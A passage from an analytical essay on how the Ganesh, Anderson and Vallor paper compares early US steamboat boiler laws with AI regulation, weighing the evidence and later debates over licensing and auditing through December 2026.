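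These checks place the break in the early 1850s, but they cannot prove that the law caused it. The paper does not separate passenger boats from boats that carried only freight, which could serve as a comparison group because they stayed under the 1838 system after 1852. If the freight boats' boilers kept exploding at the old rate while passenger boats became safer, the case for the law would be very strong.

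The figures' restriction to western rivers matters less than their end date. In the three decades after 1816, 185 steamboats blew up on those rivers and only 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. But the figures stop in 1860, five years before the Sultana exploded under the same Act, so they can show that the law had a strong early effect but not that it lasted.

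### What this means for trial and error

The result for 1852 is encouraging for Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor. Congress replaced a weak law with one that corrected known faults, and explosions fell by more than the existing trend can easily explain. Langlois and colleagues' finding in favour of the second Act is more persuasive because they set out to challenge the standard story of enlightened regulation.

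The figures for the 1838 law are less encouraging. Between 1839 and 1852, about 150 explosions on the western rivers killed more than 1,500 people. If the law did little, its value lay mainly in what Congress learned from it, and that took fourteen years. Congress could have learned faster, since it was already asking about pressure tests in 1843. Passing an imperfect law early works well only if someone monitors the results and can change the law soon.

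Regulation accounts for only part of the improvement. Boilers became safer even while the law was weak or absent, because owners and mechanics had their own reasons to prevent explosions. An explosion destroyed the owner's boat and often killed the engineer.

The statistics are least helpful for judging which tools worked. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the hydrostatic test, which is plausible on engineering grounds. But Congress introduced the test, the pressure limit, salaried inspectors and licences for engineers in a single Act, and one dummy variable measures their combined effect. The estimate therefore cannot show whether licensing added anything to inspection. Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor are tentative about licensing and recommend inspection more firmly.

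## How the analogy has been used since

Ganesh extended the steamboat argument to other technologies soon after the conference. From January to May 2023 she held a fellowship in BRAID, a British programme that brings arts and humanities research into work on responsible AI. Her report, *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem*, came out in July 2024 but describes the situation in March 2023. In it she makes much the same argument from a wider set of cases, without citing the 2022 paper.

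Ganesh compares steamboats with aviation, medicines, air pollution and finance. She uses structured, focused comparison, a method from political science in which the researcher asks the same questions about every case. She asks what lawmakers wanted, why people opposed them, how the government collected information and tested products, and which legal tools it used. The table gives some of her answers.

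| Field | British laws | An objection at the time | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Acts of 1846 and 1851 | Accidents were isolated incidents | Inspection, certified engineers, insurance, liability |
| Aviation | Regulations of 1919 | Rules would hold back innovation | Licensed pilots, registered and certified aircraft |
| Medicines | Acts of 1941 and 1968 | Newspapers would lose advertising | Licences to make and sell, labelling, limits on advertising |
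| Air pollution | Clean Air Act 1956 | An Act of 1936 was already sufficient | Smoke control areas, rules on chimneys and household fuel |
| Finance | Financial Services Act 2012 | Banks would leave London | New regulators, licensed firms, bans on products |

All these laws are British, so the steamboat entry does not cover the American Acts behind the 2022 paper. Ganesh concludes that no government got its rules right the first time, and that lawmakers rewrote the drug laws many times over a century. She also thinks governments became good at two things that AI policy needs: gathering reliable information when experts disagreed and newspapers printed myths, and dividing responsibility among the many people who contributed to a harm.

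The comparison is good evidence that governments keep returning to the same tools, but weaker evidence that the tools work. Ganesh chose five fields that the government did eventually regulate, and she did not ask whether the harm then fell. The explosion figures for the 1852 Act are better evidence on that question than anything in her table.

### What carries over to AI and what is new

Ganesh finds a present-day counterpart for most of the old tools. American agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission already take complaints about AI products and pursue false advertising. The Dutch government keeps a public register of the algorithms it uses, and medical regulators must approve devices that contain AI. She recommends creating a single body to record harms from AI in every sector, because a regulator who sees only hospitals or only banks may miss a fault common to both. She also suggests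 that governments consider licensing both systems and their users where the risk is high.

She is more cautious about insurance, which can encourage the people it covers to take more risks, as she says the 2008 financial crisis showed. Some opponents of steamboat regulation similarly feared that inspection would lead an employer to stop taking care, because he would believe an official had taken over the responsibility.

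Ganesh then describes three problems for which the older cases offer less help. One is the open-source supply chain, in which a developer can take a free model, combine it with private data and sell the result to a hospital or an employer. The law tends to hold the final user liable, but that user may not know the risks, and intellectual property law may prevent them from inspecting what they bought. Ganesh notes that food also passes through many hands, but its producers, sellers and inspectors need licences. She proposes AI licences that attach conditions to the use of a model, and stricter rules for what governments buy.

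Another problem is deciding which uses are illegitimate. A regulator can approve software without knowing how people will use it. Ganesh gives the example of a radiologist who uses AI to decide which scans to read first. The risks differ from those of reading every scan and then using the same software as a check, but a licence for the software would not distinguish between the two uses.

The last problem is that AI often makes decisions about people one at a time. If a hiring program wrongly rejects an applicant, she may never learn that it rejected others for the same reason, so she has no group with whom to sue or campaign. Ganesh proposes that governments tell people when an algorithm has made a decision about them, and that they collect and publish people's complaints. Of her three problems, this one matters most to the steamboat argument, because lawmakers cannot correct errors that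 nobody notices.

Ganesh admits that building on old policies may discourage officials from inventing new ones, lead them to repeat old failures, and limit protection to the kinds of harm that earlier laws recognised. Those laws may have left out harms to marginalised groups because nobody studied those harms at the time.

### Responsibility as care

Vallor and Ganesh used the history more philosophically in a 2023 handbook chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the imperative of responsibility*. According to the abstract, which Ganesh reproduces in *Publications*, they define responsibility as a "relational practice of social care in the exercise of power", meaning that people with power over others respond to the vulnerability this creates. They reject the idea that responsibility is a fact about someone that others can discover. AI tools cannot bear responsibility, but they give people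 new powers that existing moral and legal practices do not easily fit.

Vallor and Ganesh use steamboat engineering, consumer finance and environmental governance to argue that responsibility gaps have repeatedly forced societies to create new kinds of responsible agent. The licensed engineer of 1852, for example, answered to a public board as well as to the owner who employed him. On this view, the lack of an obviously responsible person is a reason to create such a role and does not show that the technology is ungovernable.

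Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson's 2025 study is about present-day hospitals rather than history. They interviewed 22 practitioners in the United States and Britain with experience governing AI in radiology. Hospitals differed widely in expertise, resources and the powers of their AI committees. Clinicians often did the governance work voluntarily, and some interviewees wanted central monitoring of the systems' performance.

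### Who has taken up the paper

Since the paper won its award, Ganesh has presented her work to other audiences. According to her *Talks & Presentations*, she presented her findings in April 2023 to Britain's culture department, which had commissioned the BRAID research. That November she gave an invited talk on AI supply chains at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government body. Her 2024 Cornell seminar is the only talk with steamboats in its title. The government talks show official interest in her work, but not that any department changed a policy because of it.

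A brief search found no outside work that cites the 2022 paper, though a longer search might find some. Steamboats also seem to be an unusual comparison. RAND, an American research institute, examined four precedents for AI governance: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

In *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, Nelson (2025) makes a similar argument without the steamboat analogy. She objects to the portrayal of AI as too new and fast for governments to control, and recommends applying existing laws, adding new ones where AI is distinctive, and revising policy repeatedly. Her position is close to the Edinburgh paper's, but she does not cite it, and the resemblance is not evidence that it influenced her. She adds that some companies deliberately operate where the law is unclear, citing Uber's approach to taxi regulation. A gap between law and technology can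 therefore be a business strategy as well as a result of slow lawmaking, which the steamboat history shows less clearly.

### Two opposite lessons from the same laws

Two American texts of 2026 go back to the steamboat laws themselves and reach nearly opposite advice. Neither cites Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor.

Keith Lindsey, a law student at Washington University, wrote *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* about S.B. 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have made developers assess the risks of their models and keep the ability to shut them down. Lindsey thinks it had the same faults as the 1838 Act, which told inspectors to make sure boats were safe but did not define safety. S.B. 1047 would likewise have left important technical details to a state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models.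 He concludes that AI laws should be specific, have a central enforcer with technical expertise, and cover the use of AI as well as its development.

The comparison with 1838 is only partly convincing. Congress also left details to officials in 1871, when it let the board of supervising inspectors make binding rules, and Lindsey treats that law as the successful one. The inspectors of 1838 had no common body to set a standard. S.B. 1047 would have created one, at least for California.

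Lindsey makes a stronger criticism of the bill's threshold, which was too rigid rather than too vague. The bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. He cites a projection that the cost of that much training would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A model could therefore fall outside the law because computing had become cheaper, even if the model was no safer. The bill let officials adjust the number of operations from 2027, but not lower the cost threshold. Congress had corrected a similar fault in 1871, when it replaced a fixed pressure cap for new boilers with a limit based on the strength of the metal. The equivalent for AI would be a threshold based on what a model can do, which is the direction Lindsey favours.

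Lindsey also discusses an early law that lasted too long. In 1865 the British Parliament, worried about steam engines of up to 14 tons on country roads, limited all self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. It kept the restrictions until 1896, though engineers had built much lighter cars by then. The case is awkward for the claim that imperfect early rules are acceptable because lawmakers will improve them.

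In *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, a brief for the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, Kevin Frazier uses steamboats to argue for trying a technology before regulating it. In his framework, companies spread the technology, then governments respond to proven harms with rules they can revise, and later extend the rules that work. His main evidence is how much Americans gained while regulation was light. The price of sending 100 pounds of freight upriver from New Orleans to Louisville fell from $5.00 in 1815 to $0.25 in 1860. On AI, he therefore criticises state companion-chatbot laws that have no expiry date, and prefers a Utah programme that offers companies relief from certain laws in return for information about how their products perform.

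Frazier wrongly writes that Congress in 1838 targeted engineers instead of boilers. The Act required two boiler inspections a year, and he himself describes the fee-paid inspectors who carried them out. The error affects his lesson, because waiting for better evidence might have helped if Congress had chosen the wrong target. Congress had chosen a sensible target but took fourteen years to give inspectors a way to test it.

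The gains also do not show that light regulation was necessary for them. Traffic on the western rivers still grew in 1853, the first year of the much stricter second Act. Frazier concedes that nobody can know what a stricter early law would have done, so his suggestion that it might have prevented the technical improvements is also uncertain.

Frazier and Ganesh both call for iterative regulation but disagree mainly about when to begin. Ganesh wants governments to act early because they learn from their first steps, whereas Frazier wants them to wait until they can identify a harm precisely and have the expertise to address it. But Frazier also thinks an expiry date, regular reports and a measure of success might have exposed the faults of the 1838 Act sooner. Those features would make passing an early law less risky, so they support Ganesh's position at least as well as Frazier's.

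### When society cannot afford the first error

Ganesh and Frazier both assume that a country can survive its early mistakes, as the United States did with steamboats. An explosion killed people on or near one boat, and even after the Sultana disaster, Congress could still pass a better law. Boiler design also changed slowly enough for a law to remain relevant for years.

Advanced AI may not meet these conditions. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, warn that developing it could create massive risks for society, and that company secrecy makes safety claims hard to verify. If a failure is large enough, there may be no chance to correct the rule afterward. Researchers who compare AI with nuclear power therefore stress prevention, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Speed is also a difficulty, because more than a decade passed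 between one steamboat law and the next, while *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate assessment of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

Prevention is also difficult because lawmakers must know what to prevent. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) calls it a fallacy to think that early regulation can anticipate the problems of a complex technology. In this view, people who look back at a disaster assume that earlier lawmakers had knowledge they could not have had. If that is right, governments may be unable to foresee the worst harms of AI, and those harms may be too severe to wait for and learn from.

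The Edinburgh texts do not address this directly. Ganesh wrote in her report that superintelligent machines received disproportionate attention, partly because human-level AI was unlikely within three to five years. AI has progressed so quickly since March 2023 that this timeline is now a poor reason to set the problem aside.

A better reply is that several of the tools she and her co-authors recommend work before a disaster. A licensing authority can refuse a system before anyone uses it, and a central record of incidents can reveal a fault while its effects are still small. Regulators can also make trial and error much safer by arranging for errors to happen in tests, as when the hydrostatic test exposed weak boilers without an explosion.

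The strength of this reply depends on whether AI tests can be as informative as boiler tests. An AI system with many uses has no single measure of danger like pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of confidence that an audit can provide. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. The reply therefore works well for harms that a test can reproduce, such as biased hiring decisions, but less well for rare failures that might be catastrophic.

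On speed, the authors can say that governments need not wait for a new statute. Nelson makes this case in more detail, pointing out that American agencies have applied existing consumer and disability law to AI. She also notes that NIST, the federal standards institute, issues its AI guidance in numbered versions, as a software company would. The rule-making board of 1871 served the same purpose for steamboats. These approaches shorten the time between corrections, but they can't undo an irreversible error.

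### Auditing and licensing in December 2026

The United States has adopted versions of the paper's two recommendations, though there is no sign that the paper was the reason. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December as part of a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline.

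These will be outside auditors, but not the government auditors that Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor recommended. The Edinburgh texts all predate the accord, so none compares these auditors with the steamboat inspectors of 1838, but the resemblance is close. In both cases the party being examined pays the examiner, who therefore has a reason not to displease it. The new arrangement is weaker in that an AI company will hire its own auditor, who normally only reports, whereas a federal judge appointed the steamboat inspector, who could refuse a certificate. But a large auditing firm has a reputation to protect and would lose less from offending one client than an inspector who lived on five-dollar fees.

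*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes safeguards against this conflict of interest, including disclosure of financial ties and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Under the 1852 Act, steamboat owners paid the customs office instead of the inspector. AI companies could similarly pay into a common fund, with a public body choosing the auditors. The industry would still bear the cost, but the government would not have to employ every expert itself. This matters because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, governments alone probably lack enough technical skill.

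Licensing has developed less openly. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

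The Commerce Department used a trade law to control the release of AI models, which supports the claim that governments already have powerful tools. But this approach makes trial and error harder than the licensing of 1852 did. Congress wrote down what an engineer had to prove and who would judge him, so critics could point to a faulty rule and ask for a better one. A system that depends on requests and export orders gives critics much less to correct.
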